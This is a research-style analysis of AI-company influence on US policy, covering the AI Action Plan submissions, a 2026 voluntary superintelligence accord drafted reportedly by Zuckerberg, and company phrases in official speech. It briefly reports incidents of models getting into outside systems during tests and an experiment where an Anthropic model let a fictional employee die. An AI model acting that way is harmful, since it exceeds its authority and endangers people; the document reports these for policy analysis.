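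| Chip sales to other countries | Packages of American chips, models and software for allies, with no tiers | The Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the administration moved to withdraw in May |
| Chip smuggling | Explore location checks on chips and monitor diversion with intelligence agencies | The Diffusion Rule provided for security agreements with other governments |
| Government testing of models | Testing in partnership with developers, with no new requirement to take part | The AI Safety Institute had testing agreements with companies |
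| Security of AI labs | Help developers protect their work and write standards for high-security data centres | A 2024 presidential memorandum told agencies to share threat information with developers |
| Energy for data centres | Exemptions from environmental review and use of federal land, but no gigawatt target | Biden's order on federal sites and Trump's energy emergency order, both January 2025 |
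| Federal use of AI | Give AI models to all staff who could benefit and automate military workflows | The 2024 memorandum called for faster adoption by security agencies |
| State AI laws | No override, but less federal money for states with burdensome laws | A House task force discussed an override in December 2024 |

All eight issues were on the government's agenda before March 2025, as the companies sometimes acknowledged. Anthropic praised Trump's existing efforts to expand the energy supply and based its advice on federal adoption partly on the 2024 memorandum. The companies' submissions therefore did not introduce these subjects, though they may have changed the details or helped keep an idea under consideration.

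An earlier document also doesn't prove that the government reasoned independently. Several of these documents came from the Biden administration. Trump had revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day in office, and his officials were free to drop the rest of Biden's AI policies.

Companies had also been lobbying before the comment period began. OpenAI said its submission came mostly from its Economic Blueprint, an earlier set of proposals. In September 2024, four months before Biden's order on federal sites, his aides met Altman, Amodei and Huang to discuss power for data centres. If that meeting influenced the order, researchers who start with the 2025 submissions would mistake a result of earlier lobbying for the government's own idea.

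### Was the plan an industry wish list?

Critics such as the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, have called the plan a wish list for the industry. The table partly supports this view, since the companies got much of what they wanted on testing, lab security, energy and federal use of AI.

Some groups outside the industry got very little of what they wanted. According to Carvão and colleagues, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted regular audits for bias, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted public comment on government purchases of AI. The plan includes neither. It tells officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's framework for managing AI risks.

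That instruction is easier to trace to Trump than to a company. His January order called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", as Tech Brew (2025) noted while the White House was still considering the comments. The order would have put civil rights groups at a disadvantage even if no company had commented.

The companies also failed to get several things they wanted. OpenAI asked for faster approval of AI tools under the government's cloud security rules, quicker security clearances for AI labs, and a law to speed up the building of transmission lines. The plan contains none of these, nor the protection from liability that OpenAI wanted for companies that joined its voluntary scheme.

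The refusal to override state AI laws is more complicated. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws, so the White House could not have granted this request in full. The Senate had rejected a ban on state AI laws three weeks before the plan came out. The plan's threat to withhold money from states resembles senators' proposal during that debate to tie the ban to broadband funding. In December 2025 Trump went further and ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which a July assessment of the companies' success would have missed.

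The pattern is clearest in Anthropic's requests, because the company listed them under separate headings. The plan included some form of all four requests on government testing. It included none of the four on export controls as Anthropic had written them, although it called on allies to adopt American controls. The company's skill and access were presumably the same for both subjects, so the difference probably came from what the administration, or someone else with influence over it, already wanted.

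Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* says that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" the company's submission. This is true if it means that the two documents agree, but a company's own claim is weak evidence that its submission influenced the plan. In the same statement, Anthropic still called for stricter export controls and transparency standards.

### Where the companies disagreed

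The AI Action Plan could not satisfy every company because some of their requests conflicted. Anthropic wanted to limit exports of certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Meta, which released its weights for free, argued that export controls on open models would weaken the United States. The plan let developers choose between open and closed release and promised a supportive environment for open models.

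The plan favoured open models, as Meta had asked, but many others had asked for the same. Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) reported support from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, and from other organisations outside the industry. IFP also favoured supporting open models, except those with dangerous capabilities. In 2024, the Biden administration's Commerce Department had already advised against restricting open weights. The plan would probably have favoured open models even without Meta's submission.

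On export rules for friendly countries, OpenAI wanted to relax the Diffusion Rule and Anthropic wanted to tighten it, but both would have kept its basic structure. The administration abandoned the rule two months after their submissions. That result was closer to the positions of Nvidia and of Google, which had complained about the rule's burden on cloud companies.

The companies also disagreed about compulsory testing. Anthropic said the government should require developers to test their systems if evidence showed critical national security risks. Google opposed regulatory checkpoints on model development, and OpenAI wanted participation to be "purely voluntary". The plan has no testing requirement, so the companies that opposed one got what they wanted. But the administration had opposed new burdens on developers since January.

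### Requests that others shared

Just Security, a law and policy site, found that submissions from many kinds of organisation converged on infrastructure, export controls, domestic adoption and national security. This convergence is clearest on energy. IFP's database contains 1,129 recommendations on infrastructure, including many for faster permits and the use of federal land. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not mentioned energy, officials would still have received hundreds of similar requests.

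IFP, the think tank in the table, did at least as well as the companies. It asked for security testing, standards for protecting data centres and an ambitious research programme on interpretability, the study of how AI models reach their answers. The plan includes all of these in some form, and puts the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, in charge of the interpretability programme.

On location checks for chips, the plan again followed ideas popular among security specialists. IFP found location features among the recommendations on export controls, and researchers at IAPS, another think tank, welcomed their inclusion in the plan. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls Creative Enforcement* (2025) reported that a bipartisan group in Congress was seeking related legislation. OpenAI had suggested hardware protections against smuggling, but many others supported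 similar measures.

A company may have influenced the plan even if other groups made the same request. Officials may pay more attention to OpenAI than to a think tank with the same idea, and a company may have encouraged or funded others to make the request. But influence is harder to prove in these cases, because a researcher would have to show that the company's support changed the decision when the other groups' support had not.

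### The strongest case for company influence

Government testing is the most interesting of the eight issues because the companies were not certain to succeed. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The AI Safety Institute was created under Biden, and the word "safety" in its name was unwelcome to the new administration. An administration that disliked the institute's purpose might well have closed it.

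Anthropic asked the government to preserve the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it as a single point of contact at the Commerce Department, where companies could cooperate voluntarily on security. This office would also check foreign models for back doors (hidden ways of controlling a system) and hostile influence. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department made CAISI industry's main government contact for testing and told it to look for back doors and foreign influence in rival countries' models. The plan repeated those tasks a month later.

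The redesign closely resembles OpenAI's proposal in its choice of department, single point of contact, voluntary approach and focus on foreign models. OpenAI also made its request before the redesign, so the claim that it influenced the redesign passes a hoop test. Because the administration had seemed hostile to this kind of work, this match is stronger evidence of influence than one on energy, where officials needed no persuading.

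Other explanations remain plausible. The institute was already part of the Commerce Department and already tested models through voluntary agreements, so officials could have reached much the same design by keeping what existed and removing the word "safety". The release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January gave them their own reason to examine foreign models. "Malign influence" is also standard language in American intelligence agencies, so its appearance in both texts is weaker evidence of influence. IFP and many other commenters also wanted the government to keep its testing capacity.

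OpenAI offered to cooperate on testing in return for relief from state laws, and counted 781 state AI bills that year. The government accepted the cooperation but did not provide the relief. This is consistent with officials wanting a testing centre for their own purposes, but OpenAI may instead have persuaded them about testing but not about state laws.

The best guess is that company support helped the institute survive and that OpenAI may have influenced its new role. Comparing dated Commerce Department drafts from before and after 13 March, when OpenAI sent its submission, could test this.

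### Small details in the plan

Unusual details that appear in both a submission and the plan should be better evidence of borrowing than broad themes they share. The clearest match in a name involves an investor rather than a frontier AI company. According to Carvão and colleagues, the venture capital firm True Ventures proposed an "AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center", where organisations could exchange warnings about cyberattacks. The plan creates a centre with the same name.

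Banks, power companies and others have had information sharing and analysis centres since around 2000, so anyone who wanted one for AI would probably have chosen the same name. Anthropic had modelled its own proposal on these centres. True Ventures also wanted a law to limit AI companies' liability, which the plan does not include.

Several other details in the plan are closest to IFP's submission. IFP pointed out that federal agencies could speed up permits by adopting each other's exemptions from environmental review, and the plan recommends this. IFP also mentioned an AI model that reads carbonised ancient scrolls, and the plan's introduction mentions "unraveling ancient scrolls once thought unreadable". But both details could have come from elsewhere, because a 2023 law already allowed every agency to adopt other agencies' exemptions, and the scrolls had been in the news for more than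 a year.

OpenAI's submission also lists electricians and heating and cooling technicians among the workers that AI infrastructure needs, and the plan names the same two trades. Data centres use a lot of electricity and produce a lot of heat, so two people could easily name both trades independently.

The most distinctive match between Anthropic's submission and the plan concerns federal workers. Anthropic proposed giving every government employee what would amount to an AI assistant, and the plan directs agencies to provide frontier language models to all staff whose work could benefit. This goes further than a general call for adoption. But companies that sell AI models and officials who want an efficient government could arrive at the idea independently, and the 2024 memorandum had already encouraged wider use of AI.

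Each match has an ordinary explanation, but some may still have come from the submissions, since officials had thousands of suggestions and presumably used some. The matches are spread across a think tank, an investor and two rival developers, so they don't suggest that any one company wrote the plan. The drafters seem to have taken useful ideas from several places.

### Language that companies took from officials

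Companies also took some wording from the government. OpenAI's submission opens by quoting Trump's January order, in which he promised to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". The plan's introduction uses the same phrase.

The phrase in both OpenAI's submission and the plan came from the order, though comparing only those two texts might make OpenAI look like the source. ARI (2025), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, also quoted the phrase in its submission, so companies were not the only ones to repeat the order's wording.

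OpenAI also quoted Vance's Paris speech, in which he said AI would make people "more free". Tech Brew counted 22 uses of "freedom" in the company's 15-page submission, and OpenAI presented its position on copyright as the "freedom to learn". OpenAI may have chosen the word in response to Vance, or it may have already liked it. Comparing the submission with what OpenAI sent the Biden administration on similar subjects would help show which explanation is right.

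Anthropic also adapted its language. The first sentence of its submission supports strengthening American "dominance and leadership" in AI, which closely follows the wording of the order. Washington Technology's *Inside industry's wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) observed that common themes in the industry's submissions fitted the administration's optimistic, pro-industry stance.

Companies borrowed policies as well as vocabulary from the administration. For example, OpenAI's submission endorsed several ways of financing data centres that it said the administration had already proposed. If the plan had adopted them, anyone simply counting adopted requests would have credited OpenAI with requests that began as government policy.

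In October 2025, after the plan came out, OpenAI (2025) sent the White House science office another submission, which praised the plan for recognising AI's importance to the nation. If a later policy resembles that submission, a researcher will have to exclude everything OpenAI took from the plan before treating the resemblance as evidence of OpenAI's influence.

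## Whose requests succeeded when AI executives disagreed in September 2026?

The companies' submissions to the AI Action Plan mostly asked for things that officials already wanted, which made influence hard to detect. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies disagreed in public about whether to slow AI development. Most of them then saw President Trump at a dinner or a lunch, which were held less than a week apart. Trump refused to slow development and later signed a voluntary safety accord that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly drafted. Zuckerberg probably had a lot of influence on the accord's wording, but little on Trump's refusal, which came first.

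### The call to slow down

On 11 September, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic and its rivals must slow down. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators internal access (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety, because competition law can treat an agreement between rivals to hold back products as collusion. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI also agreed. In July, 1,134 employees of AI labs had signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development.

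Trump responded on Sunday 13 September at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to stay ahead, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said "we can put guardrails", but called the people raising the subject "negative forces" who were warning of "things that won't happen".

A company doesn't need the president's permission to slow its own work. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, according to the Associated Press report by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Read the deal*. Amodei needed the antitrust waiver from the government because it would be legally risky for the companies to slow down together without it.

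### The dinner and the lunch

On Thursday 24 September, Trump gave a state dinner at the White House for the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. The guests included Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, and Musk and Huang sat at Trump's table, according to The News International's *Inside Trump's Xi dinner* (2026). Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Cirrone and Price (2026) reported in *AI leaders attend Trump-Xi state dinner as Zuckerberg rejects coordinated AI safety* that, around the time of the dinner, Zuckerberg was arguing that AI labs did not need to coordinate on safety.

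Trump and Johnson met the executives again over lunch on Tuesday 29 September. Axios had written about the lunch by the day of the dinner, so the White House had probably planned it before Zuckerberg and Johnson talked. On the morning of the lunch, Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI. Rugaber and colleagues reported that he also ruled out supporting calls for guardrails, though he had seemed open to them at Doonbeg.

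Huang sat on Trump's right at the lunch and Musk on his left. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, represented the company, as Altman was giving the keynote at its developer conference that day. The table shows each company's position and which events its leaders attended. A dash means an entry is missing, not that the answer is no.

| Company | View on slowing down | Dinner, 24 September | Lunch, 29 September | Signed the accord |
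|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For | – | Amodei | Yes |
| OpenAI | For | Altman | Brockman | Yes |
| xAI | For | Musk, at Trump's table | Musk, beside Trump | Yes |
| Meta | Against | Zuckerberg, beside Johnson | Zuckerberg | Yes |
| Nvidia | – | Huang, at Trump's table | Huang, beside Trump | Yes |
| Google | – | Pichai | Pichai | Yes |
| Microsoft | – | – | Satya Nadella | No |
| Amazon | – | Bezos | Bezos | No |

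### How the executives wrote the accord

Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea for the accord to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Johnson at the state dinner. Her Semafor report relied on one source familiar with the matter, and two others confirmed it. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, combined Gold's report with a later one from Politico, which had spoken to five people familiar with the meeting.

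After talking to Johnson, Zuckerberg spoke to Huang about principles for the executives' next meeting with Trump. Zuckerberg then sent round a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped gather support among the guests. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect of the accord, and two of the five said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text.

Between five and eight people supported the main account, depending on how many sources Semafor and Politico shared. Only two described the officials' part in it. None of the sources spoke on the record, and some may have been repeating what a colleague told them. Meta declined to comment to Politico. In public, Zuckerberg credited the group and said that the leaders had drafted the principles, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). This is consistent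 with the unnamed sources' account, since one person can write a first draft that others revise. Zuckerberg would also have had good reason not to call the document his own if he wanted rivals to sign it.

### What the accord contains

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new name for AI, is one page long with a second page of signatures. It applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the news agency ANI, gives most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

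1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment of the controls.
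4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and see that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," but it includes no penalties or timeline. The auditors' reports go to each company's own board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. When a reporter asked whether it was binding in any way, Trump replied, "I think it's morally binding" (transcript in Roll Call, *Press Gaggle*, 2026).

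Trump signed alongside Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Pichai and Zuckerberg. Nadella and Bezos attended the lunch, but Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The two companies may have objected, or they may have wanted their lawyers or boards to read the new commitment first.

The signatures can also overstate agreement. All three companies that had called for a slowdown signed a document that doesn't mention one, and a researcher who had only the signature page would conclude that six companies and the president agreed. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters that the pact was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it a start, but Amodei added that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to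 Trump's leadership.

### Who got what they asked for

Neither side got everything it wanted, as a comparison of the accord with the executives' earlier positions shows.

| Position before the lunch | Who held it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies should slow down | Amodei, Altman, Musk | Not in the accord, and Trump rejected it |
| Outside evaluators should have internal access | Amodei, with Altman promising to match him | Outside evaluators, but no stated level of access |
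| Competitors should have an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety | Amodei | Regular meetings on standards, but no waiver |
| Labs do not need to coordinate on safety | Zuckerberg | Regular meetings on standards |

Zuckerberg's draft led to an accord that includes some of the coordination he had recently called unnecessary. He may have changed his mind, or he may have added the meetings to win over Anthropic and OpenAI. Huang or the officials could also have added them. The use of outside evaluators is closer to what Amodei proposed on 11 September than to anything Trump had said he wanted.

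Preference attainment can give two executives the same score even when one got exactly what he wanted and the other did not. For example, on an invented scale from 0 (no safety commitments) to 10 (an enforced slowdown), Trump might start at 1 and the accord might be at 2, while Zuckerberg wants 2 and Amodei wants 8. Under the formula that Schneider and Baltz applied to European laws, Zuckerberg's score is |2 − 1| − |2 − 2| = 1, and Amodei's is |8 − 1| − |8 − 2| = 1. The scores are equal because the policy moved one point towards both of them, though Amodei is still six points from what he wanted.

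The equal scores may be less absurd than they look. If Amodei, Altman and Musk had not called for a slowdown, Zuckerberg might have had no reason to write a milder alternative, so the executives who lost the argument over slowing down may still have helped bring about the accord. But other pressures also favored some kind of agreement. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models got into outside systems during tests, and Mascellino connects these to the accord's language on hacking. Midterm elections were five weeks away, and Rugaber and colleagues described the lunch as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI.

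### What equal access rules out

Disagreements between executives are a useful test of whether access is enough to change policy, because when one executive wants the industry to slow down and another does not, they can't both succeed, even if both have access. Access was not enough for Musk, who sat at Trump's table on 24 September and beside him on 29 September, since Trump still rejected the slowdown that Musk had supported.

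Comparing companies that got meetings with companies that didn't can't show why some requests succeed, because officials choose whom to meet. In this case the White House invited both sides, so a difference in access can't easily explain the difference in results. That leaves the executives' other differences, chiefly what they wanted, how hard they worked for it and how Trump felt about them.

The executives had similar but not identical access. Amodei had poor relations with the administration (Basu calls him a "MAGA bogeyman"), so Trump may have discounted anything he said. Musk is a better comparison with Zuckerberg. Musk had the better seat at both meals, and when the group spoke to reporters after the lunch, he talked for 94 seconds, compared with 92 for Zuckerberg and 36 for Amodei, according to Roll Call. The Brockmans' donation to MAGA Inc. also gave OpenAI a reason to expect Trump's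 goodwill.

This test assumes that the executives used their access to ask for what they had called for in public. Musk had agreed with Amodei's call, but he may never have raised it with Trump at either meal. Brockman may also have had other priorities at the lunch. If so, Trump did not turn down a request from a man sitting next to him, and the comparison is weaker evidence of how much sitting there helps. An account of what each guest said at the table would show whether they made these requests.

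Access could still have been necessary. Zuckerberg reportedly got his idea from talking to Johnson, and he might not have written a draft if he had sat next to someone else. But many other executives also sat next to powerful people that evening, and only one executive is known to have obtained an accord.

### Did Zuckerberg change Trump's mind?

The claim that Zuckerberg turned Trump against a slowdown at the state dinner fails a hoop test, because Trump had rejected a slowdown 11 days before the dinner. Even earlier, on Thursday 10 September, the day before Amodei's call, Trump dismissed fears of human extinction outright as he left Dallas, according to Stanciuc.

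Zuckerberg could have influenced Trump earlier. He had been on the president's science council since March, and he may have spoken to Trump at other times. But Trump already preferred to leave AI companies alone before that appointment, as his January 2025 order and the AI Action Plan show. On the day of the lunch, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

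The accord suited that preference. Trump could sign it a few hours after promising not to limit AI, because the companies would limit themselves. He told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". Trump gave up almost nothing by granting the successful request, but granting the failed one would have meant accepting a slower race with China.

Trump may have shifted his view of the risks slightly. At Doonbeg he said that critics were warning of things that would not happen, but 16 days later he signed a text about biological and chemical threats and models that hack. The text listed risks for companies to manage, and he could have signed it without believing in them. The incidents over the summer had also given him a reason to sign that had nothing to do with Zuckerberg.

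There is less evidence about Johnson. He described the accord to reporters as "a statement of principles" and a set of voluntary commitments. As Speaker, he largely controls which bills the House votes on, so persuading him that voluntary standards were enough could matter more than persuading a president who already thought so. To test whether the dinner changed his mind, a researcher would need to know what he thought about AI legislation beforehand.

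### Drafting as a form of influence

Even if Trump had already chosen the direction, whoever drafts the text chooses the terms, and everyone else has to argue for changes. On this view, Zuckerberg's influence lies in details such as the lack of penalties and deadlines, which makes the accord much less burdensome for companies.

This is right about the text as a whole. As far as the reporting shows, there was no draft five days before the lunch. If Zuckerberg had written nothing, Trump might have signed nothing, a looser statement by his own staff, or something another executive had brought. It is very unlikely that either text would have had the same four layers.

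The layers resemble the terms of a 2019 privacy settlement that Zuckerberg knew well, between Facebook (now Meta) and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The settlement required an independent privacy committee of the board, an outside assessor and internal compliance officers. The resemblance fits the reports that Zuckerberg wrote the draft, but it is weak evidence by itself, because many large companies use internal auditors, outside auditors and a board committee to check their accounts. More importantly, the two differ in that the government could punish Facebook for breaking the settlement.

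The missing penalties are weaker evidence of the drafter's influence, because an administration that opposed new rules would probably have left penalties out of its own draft too. Zuckerberg also needed the signatures of competitors who disagreed with one another, and he described the result as "an accord that the whole industry could come to". Any drafter seeking industry-wide agreement would have had trouble including fines. The missing deadline is harder to explain this way, since a voluntary pledge can easily include a date. Zuckerberg, Huang or an official might have preferred to leave it out, or nobody may have thought of it.

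Comparing versions of the text would help show whose requests shaped it. Zuckerberg's draft went to several companies, so copies probably exist outside the White House. If the first version had a deadline and a later one did not, investigators could ask who removed it. If the first version already lacked penalties and nobody asked for any, that would suggest the drafter and the officials wanted the same thing from the start.

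Influence on the accord is also distinct from influence on national security policy. The commitments in the accord are the companies' own, although The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* reports that Trump compared it to a constitution and stressed that he had signed it as president. The accord changes what the government does only if officials would otherwise have imposed rules, and Trump's statements before the dinner suggest that they would not have. Even if Zuckerberg wrote most of the accord, he may therefore have changed very little government policy.

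### After the signing

Much of the accord's effect depended on decisions that Trump and the companies left for later. After the lunch, Trump said he would consult the industry and, within days, name someone to oversee the accord. He also suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". Scribner and colleagues reported that he expected to choose an AI czar within three or four days and wanted to discuss the choice with Johnson and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Consulting the companies about who should oversee them would give them a more lasting opportunity for influence than the lunch did.

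The accord sets no deadline, but researchers can still check when each company appoints an outside auditor and a board committee, and compare that with what it was doing before 29 September. Eighteen days before it signed, Anthropic had already promised to bring in outside evaluators, so if it follows through, the accord will not have been the reason. If a company with no such plans then hired an auditor, that would be better evidence that the accord changed something.

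The drafting would matter much more if Congress turned the accord into law. Legislators often start from existing text, so the four layers would become the baseline, and anyone who wanted more would have to argue for it. Zuckerberg's choices over a few days in September, such as sending auditors' reports to the board rather than the government, could then affect companies that never signed.

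## Have company phrases entered official speech?

Zuckerberg sent officials a draft, but officials also pick up executives' words from essays, testimony and interviews. When a minister repeats a company's phrase, it doesn't necessarily mean the company has changed how the minister thinks. The best-known phrase from an AI executive, "country of geniuses in a datacenter", seems to be used mostly by the company that coined it. "Super intelligence", a term several companies already used, became official American vocabulary in September 2026, but the government did not adopt the companies' policies along with the term.

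### Why a rare phrase is better evidence

A phrase is good evidence of contact with a company's ideas if officials who have encountered them are much more likely to use it than officials who haven't. Suppose 5 per cent of the first group would at some point say "country of geniuses", compared with one in 10,000 of the second. Hearing an official say it would then multiply the odds of contact by 0.05/0.0001, or 500. For "AI race", the figures might be 60 and 50 per cent, which would multiply the odds by only 1.2.

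Contact in this sense includes merely reading an essay, so even a ratio of 500 doesn't show that anyone lobbied the official. A rare phrase also becomes weaker evidence of contact as it spreads. Once newspapers have quoted it so often that 1 per cent of officials with no link to the company use it, the ratio falls from 500 to 5.

An official's use of a company phrase is much stronger evidence of contact with the company than silence is evidence of no contact. If only 5 per cent of officials who know the phrase ever repeat it, one official's silence multiplies the odds of contact by about 0.95, which barely changes them. If 20 officials stay silent, and each decides independently, the multiplier is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, which is a modest reason to doubt that all 20 had contact.

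Tracing a phrase takes four steps:

1. Find the first use, and look for earlier ones with slightly different wording.
2. List the later uses with the speaker, date and setting, including those by the company itself.
3. Separate quotation, where the speaker credits someone else, from criticism and from adoption, where officials use the phrase as their own.
4. Check whether policy changed after officials adopted the phrase, and in which direction.

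Text-matching software can help with the first two steps, but transcripts vary in spelling and contain errors. Anthropic spells the last word of its phrase "datacenter", the House of Representatives' transcript has "data center", and a British record would probably have "data centre". The House stenographer also typed "fret landscape" for "threat landscape" in the same testimony. A search for the company's exact wording would miss these variants.

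### "Country of geniuses in a datacenter"

Amodei introduced the phrase in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay. He used it to summarize what he called powerful AI, meaning systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. He thought such systems could arrive as early as 2026.

| Date | Speaker | Setting |
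|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei | *Machines of Loving Grace* |
| January 2025 | Amodei | Essay on DeepSeek, arguing for chip export controls |
| February 2025 | Amodei | Statement on the Paris AI summit |
| June 2025 | Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy | Written and spoken testimony to a House committee |
| January 2026 | Amodei | *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on AI's risks |

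Every use in the table is by Anthropic. Its March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan also gave officials much of the essay's definition, including the comparison with Nobel Prize winners. Amodei's use of the phrase shifted toward security over time. In the first essay, he used it mostly to describe how AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty. By January 2026, he was asking readers how a national security adviser should respond if a country of 50 million geniuses suddenly appeared.

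Clark's testimony is the best opportunity to see how officials responded to the phrase, because he put it directly to the House committee on competition with China. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), he called it "a useful conceptual framework" for technology that he thought companies could build by late 2026 or early 2027. He then read nearly the same passage aloud at the hearing on 25 June.

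The Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, questioned Clark soon afterwards, but neither repeated the phrase in those exchanges (transcript, U.S. House of Representatives, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Moolenaar had opened with older comparisons, calling AI "the space race of the 21st century" and describing a new Cold War.

Krishnamoorthi did use a term that AI companies had made popular. He warned about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require such systems to be aligned with human values. He adopted the term as his own, but it is weak evidence of any company's influence because researchers were using it in the 1990s, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He also quoted a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI, and added that people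 should be building safer AI instead. A simple count of company phrases would include that quotation, even though he was criticising the company.

Krishnamoorthi also repeated something he could only have learned from Anthropic. He asked Clark whether Claude could guess what a person had left out of a year of diary entries, and said Clark had told him in an earlier meeting about trying this with Clark's own diary. This is better evidence of contact than a matching phrase, because Krishnamoorthi named his source. But he then immediately pressed Clark about an experiment in which an Anthropic model let a fictional employee die, so an official who receives material from a company may use it to challenge that company.

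Krishnamoorthi and Clark agreed about policy but did not share the phrase. Krishnamoorthi asked, "we shouldn't be selling them our highest-end chips, right?", and Clark agreed. Krishnamoorthi's question already stated his view, and Moolenaar had already introduced a bill to track advanced chips after sale. Anthropic may have helped form these views at earlier meetings, but the members did not get them from that morning's testimony.

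No prominent American, British or EU official is known for adopting Anthropic's phrase. One may well have done so in a little-noticed speech or committee session, and only a systematic search of hearing transcripts, the Congressional Record and ministers' speeches could rule that out. The great majority of easily documented uses are the company's own. Anthropic has therefore had little visible success in spreading the phrase among officials, though it may have persuaded some of the idea.

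The outcomes of Clark's requests suggest that the phrase is a poor guide to policy, because looking only for it would miss both his partial success and his failure. He asked for stronger controls on chip exports to China, more government testing of models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies. The H20 reversal a few weeks later went against his first request. The AI Action Plan supported the other two, but the Commerce Department had announced the centre's new role before Clark testified, and his testimony welcomed the announcement.

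### Races and Manhattan Projects

The word "race" is much more common in official speech, but companies have often borrowed it from officials. In May 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, opened by claiming that "America has to beat China in the AI race," according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. In his written testimony, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the senators that their notice "aptly refers to an 'AI race'" and that he would explain how to win it (Smith, in *Winning the AI race*). He credited the committee with the wording, so nobody has to infer from dates who borrowed it from whom, although the committee hadn't invented it.

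Governments were treating AI as a national contest long before today's companies existed. In 1983, fear that Japan would lead in advanced computing helped the Pentagon's research agency win money for a large AI programme. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, at Cambridge, published a paper on the dangers of talking about an AI race. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who testified alongside Clark, recalled seven years later that he had watched Xi Jinping's New Year speech from his Pentagon office in 2018, noticed a popular book on machine learning on the shelf behind Xi, and taken it as a sign of China's intentions. If his memory is accurate, he reached a conclusion about Chinese competition without any help from a company.

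OpenAI, which did not coin the word "race," first used it as a warning. In its 2018 charter, the company worried that late-stage AGI development could become a competitive race that left too little time for safety. By 2025, it was instead asking the government to help America stay ahead of China.

Speakers at the June 2025 hearing used the idea of a race to support different policies. Moolenaar compared it to the space race and called for strict export controls. Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, preferred to call it a long-term competition and warned that export controls alone would not be enough. Clark said that winning was necessary but not sufficient, because companies also had to get safety right. Beall distinguished ordinary commercial and military rivalry from a race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". For the latter, he suggested a narrow dialogue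 with China if dangerous systems seemed close. Counting uses of the word "race" would group all these positions together.

The word "race" has continued to spread. In his November 2025 order creating the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, President Trump stated that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). Two months later, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said "We are in a race for the future" (Kendall, *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, 2026). She could have taken the wording from a company, an American official, a newspaper or an adviser who wanted a strong opening, so the word is almost useless for identifying its source.

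The same order compared the Genesis Mission with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. AI executives had already made similar comparisons. Sam Altman told the New York Times in 2019 that OpenAI aspired to the Manhattan Project's level of ambition. But American politicians have used the comparison for decades to argue for large technical programmes. In 1973, President Nixon called for energy independence "with the determination of the Manhattan Project".

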